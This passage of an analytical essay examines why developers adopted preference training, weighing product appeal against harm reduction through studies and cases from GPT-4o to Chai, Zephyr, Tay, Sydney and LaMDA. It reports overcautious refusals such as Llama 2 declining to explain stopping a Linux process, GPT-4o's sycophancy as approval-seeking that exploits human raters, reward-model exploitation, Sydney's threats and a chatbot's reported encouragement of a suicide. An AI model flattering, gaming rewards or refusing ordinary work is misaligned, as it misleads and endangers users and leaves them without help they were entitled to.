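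A company with a better model can also refuse more often and stay competitive. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate how moderation affects market shares. Proprietary models refused more often than open models but gave better answers and kept larger shares. Their stricter moderation let weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts. The estimates suggest that refusals lose some business and the leading companies accepted the loss. However, votes on a free site are only a proxy for sales.

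### Refusals that users mind less

How a model refuses affects how negatively users respond. Among ethical refusals in the Arena data, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. Kireyev found a similar pattern for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, where short refusals reduced continued use by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. Longer refusals often give a reason or suggest an alternative, though length is a crude measure of either.

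Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive made almost no difference to these reactions. OpenAI's safe-completions method trains models to give this kind of answer, so a developer can sometimes avoid much of the user dissatisfaction that refusals cause without giving dangerous details.

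Explaining a refusal also helps when the model doesn't know the answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. But participants were still more satisfied with hallucinations, meaning answers the model had made up, than with refusals, even though a made-up answer can hurt the person who asked for it. On this evidence, training a model on immediate satisfaction could teach it to guess.

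### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode explains it as a model pursuing approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge it, instead of giving better answers.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

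OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

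OpenAI did not publish the weights it put on the signals, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. An honest criticism scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while praise scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the totals are

honest criticism: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76
praise: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

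and training favours the criticism. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the criticism scores 0.64 and the praise 0.72, so training favours the praise. Neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which evaluate a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts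 and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of watching early use and feedback, the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is good evidence that training on user approval can produce a model that scores well on user satisfaction but is less safe. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also published no figures from the A/B test, so the size of the gain in satisfaction is unknown.

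The episode is mixed evidence of motive. OpenAI released the version because users liked it, despite doubts from its own experts. It then withdrew that version even though it had tested well with users, and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. But users had complained publicly, and a chatbot with a reputation for empty praise is a worse product. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would suit a company protecting its customer base as well as one trying to prevent harm.

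### Whether users want more flattery

Later evidence suggests that the demand for flattery has limits. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions on topics such as investments, public policy and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to neither.

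The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's initial view. For the more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers measured this willingness with a choice that could affect which chatbot a participant got later.

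They also found less harm than most experts had predicted. Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it gave them useful information along with agreement. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people further towards their initial leanings than having no chatbot.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's, since approval may rise with a little flattery and fall with a lot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near the level users like best. Developers would then have little reason to add flattery and little commercial reason to remove it. They also compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models and found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Their tasks were structured economic decisions, though, and someone seeking reassurance during a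 personal crisis may respond differently.

### What consumers would pay for

Surveys offer some support for the idea that safety sells. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each participant chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price, whether staff might read conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The choices give each feature a weight, and its value in dollars is

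value = −(weight of the feature) / (weight of one extra dollar in price)

By this measure, users valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than any other feature. They valued privacy more when a task was sensitive. So people may pay for a protection they can't observe, once someone describes it to them. But the plans were hypothetical, and privacy protects the customer. None of the features concerned harm to other people, and a ban on human review could even make misuse harder to detect.

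Zou, who works at the company Profound, also asked which assistants people trusted. Among those who ranked both, 59% placed Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%, so trust alone did not determine which assistant people used most. Among Claude's users, 34% paid for it, compared with 32% of ChatGPT's. Participants may also have had privacy, accuracy or familiarity in mind when they ranked the companies.

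In the survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an AI service, with odds about 1.5 times as high. Among those willing to pay something, trust had no clear relation to the amount. The correlation between trust and willingness to pay is also ambiguous, because people who find AI useful may be more willing both to trust it and to pay for it.

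Business customers may value harm reduction more than these consumers do, because a chatbot's bad behaviour can damage their reputations. They may pay for refusals that their users dislike, though they also lose business when the chatbot refuses innocent requests. Votes from individual users reflect that lost business but not the damage to reputation.

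## Products that had one benefit without the other

Some real products come close to showing what a developer would do if preference training offered only one of its two benefits. User ratings don't show this, only what people like. Several developers used preference training, or something very like it, to make a product more appealing, with no stated aim of reducing harm. Other companies released chatbots that attracted great interest and then produced abusive or false text.

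### Chai: rewarding replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters such as friends, mentors and fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues argued that such chatbots should be engaging and entertaining, and tried to make users come back more often.

The researchers' chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. Paying people to rank replies would have been slow and expensive, so they labeled replies based on what users did. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages and didn't request a different reply. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict this. For each user message, the chatbot then generated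 four replies, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

Unlike in standard preference training, the researchers trained the reward model on labels for single replies instead of comparisons, and used it only to select among the chatbot's replies, without changing the chatbot itself. They described this method as a first step towards reinforcement learning.

They tested three reward models for thirty days, each on a separate group of at least 10,000 new users, and compared them with the same chatbot without a reward model:

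| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative changes, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If 10 of every 100 new users would normally still be active after a month, a 30% increase would raise that to 13. The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so the choice of label mattered a great deal even for engagement alone.

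The paper reports no safety test, but Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a character on the same app, Chai. His widow, who supplied chat logs to a Belgian newspaper, said the chatbot had encouraged him. Chai's founders told Vice that they had applied RLHF to the model and that making it "more emotional, fun and engaging" was their own work. Nobody has compared the chatbot with a version that lacked that work, so the case doesn't establish that optimising for engagement contributed to the death. Chai responded by adding a message that offers help when a conversation turns to something unsafe. Vice's reporters then tested the app and found that it still produced very harmful content on request.

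Lu, Korshuk and colleagues reported in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (April 2023) that some moderation could raise user retention on Chai, while heavy-handed moderation seemed to hurt the experience. This is a direct argument that harm reduction can benefit a product, though it comes from a company studying its own product.

Two months later came a fuller account of Chai's safeguards. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, described running thousands of logged conversations through each new character and rejecting characters whose replies an automatic classifier judged unsafe. They measured progress as

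score = (words on a list of unsafe words) / (all words in that day's conversations)

The list covered hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The score fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, so Chai had apparently done some safety work before the death became public. But the score is a poor measure of the most serious harm. A chatbot can encourage a desperate person to attempt suicide without using any word on the list, and a reply that mentions suicide to urge someone to get help could raise the score.

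### Zephyr and the first Mistral chat models

Zephyr is a clearer case. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) developed this small model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They wanted it to do what users intended, and they wrote in *Zephyr* that their work did not consider safety, such as whether the model produced harmful output or illegal advice.

The researchers started from Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral, and first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues written by one of OpenAI's models. An early version often opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so they removed such replies from the data. They then took 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models, and used scores that GPT-4 had given the answers for qualities such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness.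 For each prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected.

The last stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same goal as RLHF but no separate reward model. If a model met that goal perfectly, the reward for any answer could be worked out from the model itself:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

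P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

m = β · [ log( π(A|x) / π_start(A|x) ) − log( π(B|x) / π_start(B|x) ) ]

Training adjusts the model to make the predicted chance that A wins high whenever A is the preferred answer. Tunstall and colleagues set β to 0.1. With that setting, if training has made A ten times as likely as it was and B a tenth as likely, m is about 0.46 and the predicted chance that A wins is about 61%. The whole process took a few hours on 16 processors.

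The researchers also tested what each stage contributed. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score answers out of 10, and AlpacaEval uses it to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without supervised fine-tuning | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then imitation of the best-scored answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
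| Supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then three passes of DPO (the released model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

One pass of DPO raised the MT-Bench score but changed the AlpacaEval win rate by well under the margin of error. Three passes improved both. Training the model only to imitate the best-scored answers made it worse, which suggests that the gain came from comparing good answers with worse ones. However, GPT-4 judged the answers, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that it tends to favour long answers and models trained on its own output.

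The researchers' published examples fit their stated aim. When asked to write a scam text message, the model complied both before and after DPO, though after DPO it added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. The researchers thought that including adversarial examples in the preference data would probably make the model safer. They could have done this with the same method but chose to leave it for later work.

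Mistral's first chat model performed well without preference training. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning the base model on public instruction data and mentions no preference comparisons. On a website where people chose between anonymous answers, they preferred the model's answers to those of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 5,020 times to 4,143, or about 55% of the time, although Meta had used preference training to make its model both helpful and safe.

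Mistral treated safety as an option for customers. The Mistral 7B paper recommends that public-facing products use "guardrails", a short instruction added to every request that tells the model to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. With this instruction, the model declined all of a set of 175 unsafe prompts, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.84 to 6.58. Meta's longer instruction reduced it to 6.38. Jiang and colleagues also pointed out that Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process when given Meta's instruction. A company could therefore decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, which fits the view that only some customers would want harm reduction.

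Mistral added a preference stage within months. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a larger model on instructions and then used DPO. In December 2023 the resulting model had 1121 Elo points on Chatbot Arena, level with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was 44 points above the largest Llama 2 chat model, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. The paper doesn't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the stronger base model. The only harm it discusses is bias, and its bias figures are for the base model before either kind of fine-tuning.

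### Image generators trained for visual appeal

Developers of image generators also adopted preference training, and their aim was plainly to make better-looking pictures. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Calculating the exact probability that such a model will produce a given image is difficult, so developers can't apply DPO directly. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces that probability with a measure of how well the model removes noise from the image. Training makes the model better than it was at removing noise from images people preferred, and worse at removing it from images they rejected. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the method as a way to steer a model towards outputs that people prefer, with no mention of harm.

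Wallace and colleagues trained SDXL, a popular open image generator, on about 850,000 pairs of images that people had compared online. In their tests, raters preferred the new model's images to the original's about 70% of the time on one standard set of prompts.

Later work aimed at more specific faults. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), a survey, describes one variant that corrects distorted bodies and poses by treating real photographs as the preferred images. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) separates visual appeal, matching the prompt and general human preference, which developers often combine. Each goal had its own automatic scorer for training, and none of the scorers measured harm. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes using several scorers together, and also training directly on live human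 ratings.

The Chinese company Alibaba used preference training for Qwen-Image, an image generator it released in August 2025. Annotators picked the best and worst of several images made from the same prompt. Alibaba trained the model on these choices with DPO, then refined it with reinforcement learning.

Image companies limit harmful pictures mainly by filtering the training images, blocking certain prompts and checking the results. These safeguards are separate from preference training, so a wish to make image generators harmless can't explain why preference training spread among them. Its spread there is probably the clearest evidence that developers would adopt preference training for product quality alone.

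### Tay and Galactica: harmful and false output

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example of a product that suffered because it lacked harm reduction. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain young Americans. Users quickly got it to post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. The company said it had built Tay from anonymised public data and material written by its staff, including improvisational comedians, and that Tay learned from its conversations, but it never published the full method.

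Abusive output alone can end a product, as it did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft apologised within days, which suggests that the damage to its reputation was a commercial reason to avoid a repeat. Tay appeared a year before Christiano and colleagues' paper on learning from human preferences, so it isn't evidence of what preference training would have achieved.

Meta released the language model Galactica on 15 November 2022 as a tool for scientists that could summarise research, write encyclopedia-style articles and solve mathematical problems. Meta had trained it on scientific papers, textbooks, reference works and some example instructions, but had not used RLHF. Scientists found that it wrote nonsense that sounded authoritative, including an article about the history of bears in space, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after two days.

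Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF by a method similar to InstructGPT's. ChatGPT was an immediate success even though it also invented facts. Preference training may not explain the difference, because the companies presented the two products differently. Meta offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, the use for which invented facts are most damaging. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a general assistant, with a warning that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and people could enjoy it for poems or computer code without needing it to be reliable.

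Galactica's failure was also largely a failure to be helpful. Some critics worried about convincing scientific disinformation, but even a scientist unconcerned about misuse had good reason to stop using it.

### Sydney and the products Google held back

Microsoft opened a chatbot for its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name, and insulted or threatened people. It told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

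Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, but it hasn't published how it trained the chatbot's behaviour. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had used supervised fine-tuning on dialogues and skipped RLHF. Those guesses are unconfirmed, and people who accept them still disagree about whether better example dialogues would have prevented the problem.

Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot running after it behaved badly. It responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges, began relaxing that limit within days, and announced in early March that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. The bad behaviour therefore did not destroy demand, and the publicity may even have attracted curious people. But the limit made the product less useful to everyone, including users who had never seen it misbehave. If better training could have made the limit unnecessary,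 reducing harm would have made the product more helpful.

Google had worried about such problems earlier and released nothing comparable. It announced LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021. In a January 2022 paper its researchers described a method with some resemblance to Chai's. Crowdworkers labelled the model's replies for quality and safety, and the researchers trained the model to predict those labels. LaMDA would write several candidate replies, discard those with a low predicted safety score and rank the rest by

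quality = 3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted chance that a crowdworker would give the reply that label. This wasn't RLHF, but it used human judgments to improve both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Google nevertheless gave the general public no access to LaMDA except through a narrow trial app in 2022. According to press reports that December, its leaders told staff that a large company had more reputation to lose than a small start-up, and that people expected accurate answers from Google. These fears were reasonable, as the launch of Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, showed in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion, though investors may also have been reacting to new competition from Microsoft.

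Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. It had held LaMDA back for nearly two years because of the risk of bad output. That risk remained, but the commercial cost of staying out of the market had changed more. A company that cared about harm mainly because it could damage its reputation and sales would behave this way. A company that cared about harm itself might also have released Bard if it thought its rivals' products were more harmful, but the timing fits the commercial explanation better.

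### What more recent recipes reward

Since 2024, several developers have published detailed descriptions of how they turn a base model into an assistant, though leading commercial developers reveal much less. The published descriptions show what developers use preference comparisons for now that they have other ways to improve models' mathematics and programming.

Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 describes six rounds of training. In each round, annotators compared answers, and a reward model trained on their choices picked the best of several new answers for supervised fine-tuning. Meta then trained the model further with DPO. Most of the comparisons came from general conversation in English, with smaller shares for programming, reasoning and other languages. Meta added separate safety examples to both kinds of training, including innocent requests that sounded dangerous. It tracked how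 often the models produced harmful answers and how often they wrongly refused, and found that smaller models needed a larger share of safety data.

Tülu 3, released in November 2024 by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, added a third stage after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The developers called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a reward only when a computer can check that it has got a mathematics problem right or followed an exact instruction, such as a word limit. The results for the 8-billion-parameter version separate the stages:

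| Stage | MATH (mathematics problems) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.5% | 12.4% | 93.1% |
| After DPO | 42.0% | 33.5% | 87.2% |
| After verifiable rewards | 43.7% | 34.5% | 85.5% |

Preference training produced most of Tülu 3's helpfulness gain. It nearly tripled the model's win rate against GPT-4's answers, according to an AI judge, and produced most of the gain in mathematics. The model's harmlessness came from the supervised examples. Its safety score was highest before preference training and fell by about six points during it. The fall is not surprising, because the comparisons came mainly from an AI model that scored answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.

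DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) relied far more on automatic checks. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding it for correct final answers and the right format. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and a good assistant must do more than solve problems with checkable answers.

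For the finished R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back human-style preferences near the end of training. One reward model, trained on pairs of answers, scored the helpfulness of the final answer. Another, trained on individual responses labeled safe or unsafe, scored the whole response for harm, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because the model could learn to exploit them if training went on too long. This stage improved scores on tests of user preference much more than scores in mathematics or programming.

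| Recipe | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Human comparisons | Safety examples and comparisons | Comparisons, plus examples that a computer had checked |
| Tülu 3 | AI comparisons | Mostly supervised examples | AI comparisons, then automatic checks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reward model trained on pairs | Reward model trained on safe/unsafe labels | Mostly automatic checks |

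Automatic checks have taken over part of preference training's earlier job, but it still handles qualities that a computer can't verify, such as how clear an explanation is or how good a story is. For tasks like these, Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, compares its own answers against written criteria. Developers can also make answers harmless without preference training. Llama 3's developers used comparisons for this, but those of Tülu 3 and R1 relied mainly on other methods. Chinese developers also have to comply with national rules on what their models may say, which gives them a reason for harmlessness training largely separate from concern for users or ethics.

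### Other reasons products succeed or fail

Comparisons between products can easily give preference training too much credit, because the strength of the base model also matters a great deal. Mistral's first chat model beat a Llama 2 model nearly twice its size without any known preference training, so DPO can't fully explain a high rank for Zephyr. The Zephyr and Tülu 3 papers each compare training stages on one base model, which is much better evidence.

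Chai measured some of these other influences. When its researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became about 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Replacing the chatbot with another version of GPT-J, fine-tuned by other developers, lengthened conversations by about 17%, while adding the reward model lengthened them by about 37%. On that app, at least, choosing replies by predicted engagement affected conversation length more than reply speed or a different fine-tuned version did. Irvine and colleagues compared groups using the app at the same time, so publicity and price were the same for both.

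None of the famous launches was a controlled test of preference training, because the products also differed in other ways. ChatGPT was free and had a convenient chat window. Galactica faced an expert audience looking for scientific errors. Microsoft promoted Bing's chatbot and released it when interest in chatbots was at its height. Tay used much older technology and learned in public, where hostile users could influence it. These cases show how companies responded to harmful output, but they are weak evidence of how much preference training contributed to a product's success.

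### Which explanations the cases support

The evidence is strongest for helpfulness gains, if helpfulness includes entertainment and visual appeal. Chai, Hugging Face and the developers of image generators all used preference training or a similar method without trying to reduce harm, and each measured an improvement. The answer to the first adoption test is therefore a fairly clear yes.

However, Hugging Face's decision to leave out safety is also what one would expect if harm reduction mattered as a product benefit, because the developer of a small research model has no banks or airlines as customers and little reputation to protect. In these cases, companies generally put more effort into safety when they had more customers or reputation to lose. Mistral offered its safety instruction for public-facing products, Google delayed LaMDA because it feared damage to its reputation, and Chai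 argued that moderation could keep users. Microsoft had to withdraw Tay and restrict Sydney, which shows why a company would care about reducing harm.

That also supports a limited yes to the second test for companies with enough to lose. These companies wanted less harmful output, but none of the cases shows a company adopting preference training for that purpose alone, and Mistral and Google used other methods.

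Imitation clearly influenced the choice of method. Irvine and colleagues based their three stages on InstructGPT, and so did Tunstall and colleagues. But both groups left out the parts concerned with harm and tested whether the rest worked for their own purpose, which is hard to reconcile with blindly copying a successful product. Tools that need less compute, such as DPO, also made the method easy to try.

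These products offer little evidence that developers pursued harm reduction for its own sake. The closest evidence comes from the December 2023 Chatbot Arena ratings that Jiang and colleagues reproduced. Anthropic's first Claude scored 1149 points, Claude 2.0 scored 1131 and Claude 2.1 scored 1117, so each new version did worse with voters than the last. If greater caution caused the decline, Anthropic was accepting a drawback that its users could notice. But the ratings don't show what caused the decline, and Anthropic also sold to businesses that might have wanted a more cautious model.

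## What developers and researchers said about their reasons

OpenAI explained why it adopted preference training when it changed its default model in January 2022, and Anthropic gave its own view a few months later. After ChatGPT's release, people who had worked on RLHF argued with critics about how much the method mattered commercially. Most of these developers and researchers cited both usefulness and safety, so their examples are often more informative than their lists of benefits.

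### OpenAI's change of default

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API, the paid service through which other companies use its models. Customers had been testing an earlier version there since January 2021. OpenAI said InstructGPT was the first use of its alignment research in its product, and that a key motivation was to increase helpfulness and truthfulness while reducing harms and biases.

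OpenAI said GPT-3 wasn't aligned with its users. "Aligned" here covers both writing the summary a customer asked for and avoiding abuse. OpenAI also acknowledged limits to the safety gains, calling the fall in toxicity small and warning that models better at following instructions might be easier to misuse. These admissions suggest that it wasn't only trying to advertise safety.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, illustrated the change from GPT-3 to InstructGPT with an example unrelated to harm. According to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), he said that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang instead. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

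Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a longer-term reason. He told Axios that as AI systems become more powerful and make more consequential decisions, it will matter more that they follow their operators' intentions, including unstated ones. If that was a large part of OpenAI's motive, the company built InstructGPT partly as practice for controlling later systems. That motive would be harm reduction for its own sake, though most of the harm was still in the future.

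Sutskever also told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective" the safer, more aligned models were doing much better. Leike told the publication that customers with access to InstructGPT already preferred it, and that it handled about half of the API's traffic before it became the default.

The traffic figure is stronger evidence than the stated reasons because it describes what customers did. OpenAI had piloted the InstructGPT models with selected customers, so their share of traffic from customers who had a choice may have been above half. The figure doesn't show why customers chose InstructGPT. But it was much better than its predecessor at following instructions and only slightly less toxic, so safety was probably not the main attraction.

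OpenAI's researchers considered the safety work unfinished. According to Scale AI's (2022) summary of a talk by Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper, helpfulness and truthfulness had improved, but harmlessness would take further work and probably more human feedback. InstructGPT was already the default, so OpenAI had evidently not made harmlessness a condition of adopting it.

Some outsiders saw a reason besides safety to adopt preference training. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short comment from soon after InstructGPT's release, recommended the work even to people interested only in capabilities, because a small model had matched one about 100 times larger.

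### Anthropic, and OpenAI after ChatGPT

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they saw little reason to deploy large models without preference training, because the trained models were more usable. They regarded aligned behaviour as one more skill that a large model could learn without losing others. Anthropic had no chatbot on sale at the time, so they were judging what developers should want rather than reporting what customers had bought. Their emphasis on usability is still notable because the company was founded around safety.

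Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Lex Fridman in March 2023 that the base model did well on tests but wasn't easy to use, and that RLHF made it more useful with remarkably little data. He also thought the division between alignment and capability was fuzzier than people assumed. That month, Leike told MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than models OpenAI had offered for almost a year, but he thought it was closer to what people wanted, easier to access and more helpful.

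By May 2024, GPT-4 had gained about 100 Elo points on Chatbot Arena since its release. A 100-point lead means a win rate of about 64%. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month that most of the gain came from post-training, meaning all the training that follows the base model. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can account for only part of the gain.

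In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic said commercial success was central to its mission because revenue supports research on advanced models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. A developer who believes this can sincerely give both safety and sales as reasons for making a model more helpful.

### Christiano and Habryka on what sold ChatGPT

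Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023 to answer people in AI safety who thought the method had done more harm than good. They argued, among other things, that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

His own reason for developing RLHF was to make harder safety research possible. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He wanted to show that it could be done, so that researchers could move on to cases where people can't easily judge an answer themselves. One proposal for such cases was to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

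Christiano's team improved RLHF for summarising text until it seemed ready for commercial use. Others on the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, an effort that Ryan Lowe eventually led. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, a year before InstructGPT became the default model in OpenAI's API.

He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because supervised fine-tuning on good examples worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious problems. He thought ChatGPT had caused such excitement because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, and that someone would have shown them sooner or later, probably by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

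Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano published the post, disagreed. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3.

They also disagreed about whether other developers would have used RLHF without the safety researchers. Habryka pointed out that no capabilities-focused lab apart from OpenAI had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that Schulman's team would have done RLHF or something equally good, and that developers would have adopted it once it mattered commercially.

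DeepMind is a partial counterexample to Habryka's claim. In September 2022 it published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger effort to fine-tune language models this way, had since moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow. Sparrow therefore doesn't show that a lab with no link to the original group would have used RLHF.

Habryka and Christiano mainly disagreed about whether supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had much the same effect as RLHF. The InstructGPT experiment supports Habryka on quality, since raters clearly preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one. Mistral's first chat model gives Christiano some support, because it did well with users without any known preference training.

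Christiano also called the difference between OpenAI's davinci-002 and davinci-003 modest, although only the later model had a reinforcement learning stage. But as commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted, OpenAI said it might have trained different models on different data. The earlier model had also learned from highly rated answers, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would perform without human judgments. On the available evidence, imitation alone made a noticeably worse assistant, but it isn't clear that a somewhat worse assistant would have failed if people could use it in the same free chat window.

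Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about how much investment ChatGPT had brought in. Habryka estimated that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total investment at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make the increase 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano did not accept Habryka's view that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

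Both accounts imply that RLHF spread mainly because it improved products. If Christiano was right that companies would have adopted it anyway once it became profitable, they did not need a safety motive. He defended the early research by arguing that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters.

### Embarrassing output as an obstacle to sales

Habryka argued that companies needed RLHF to sell a chatbot at all, partly because it reduced harmful output. He thought RLHF gave developers finer control over a chatbot, including the ability to stop it from saying controversial things. He described such statements as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

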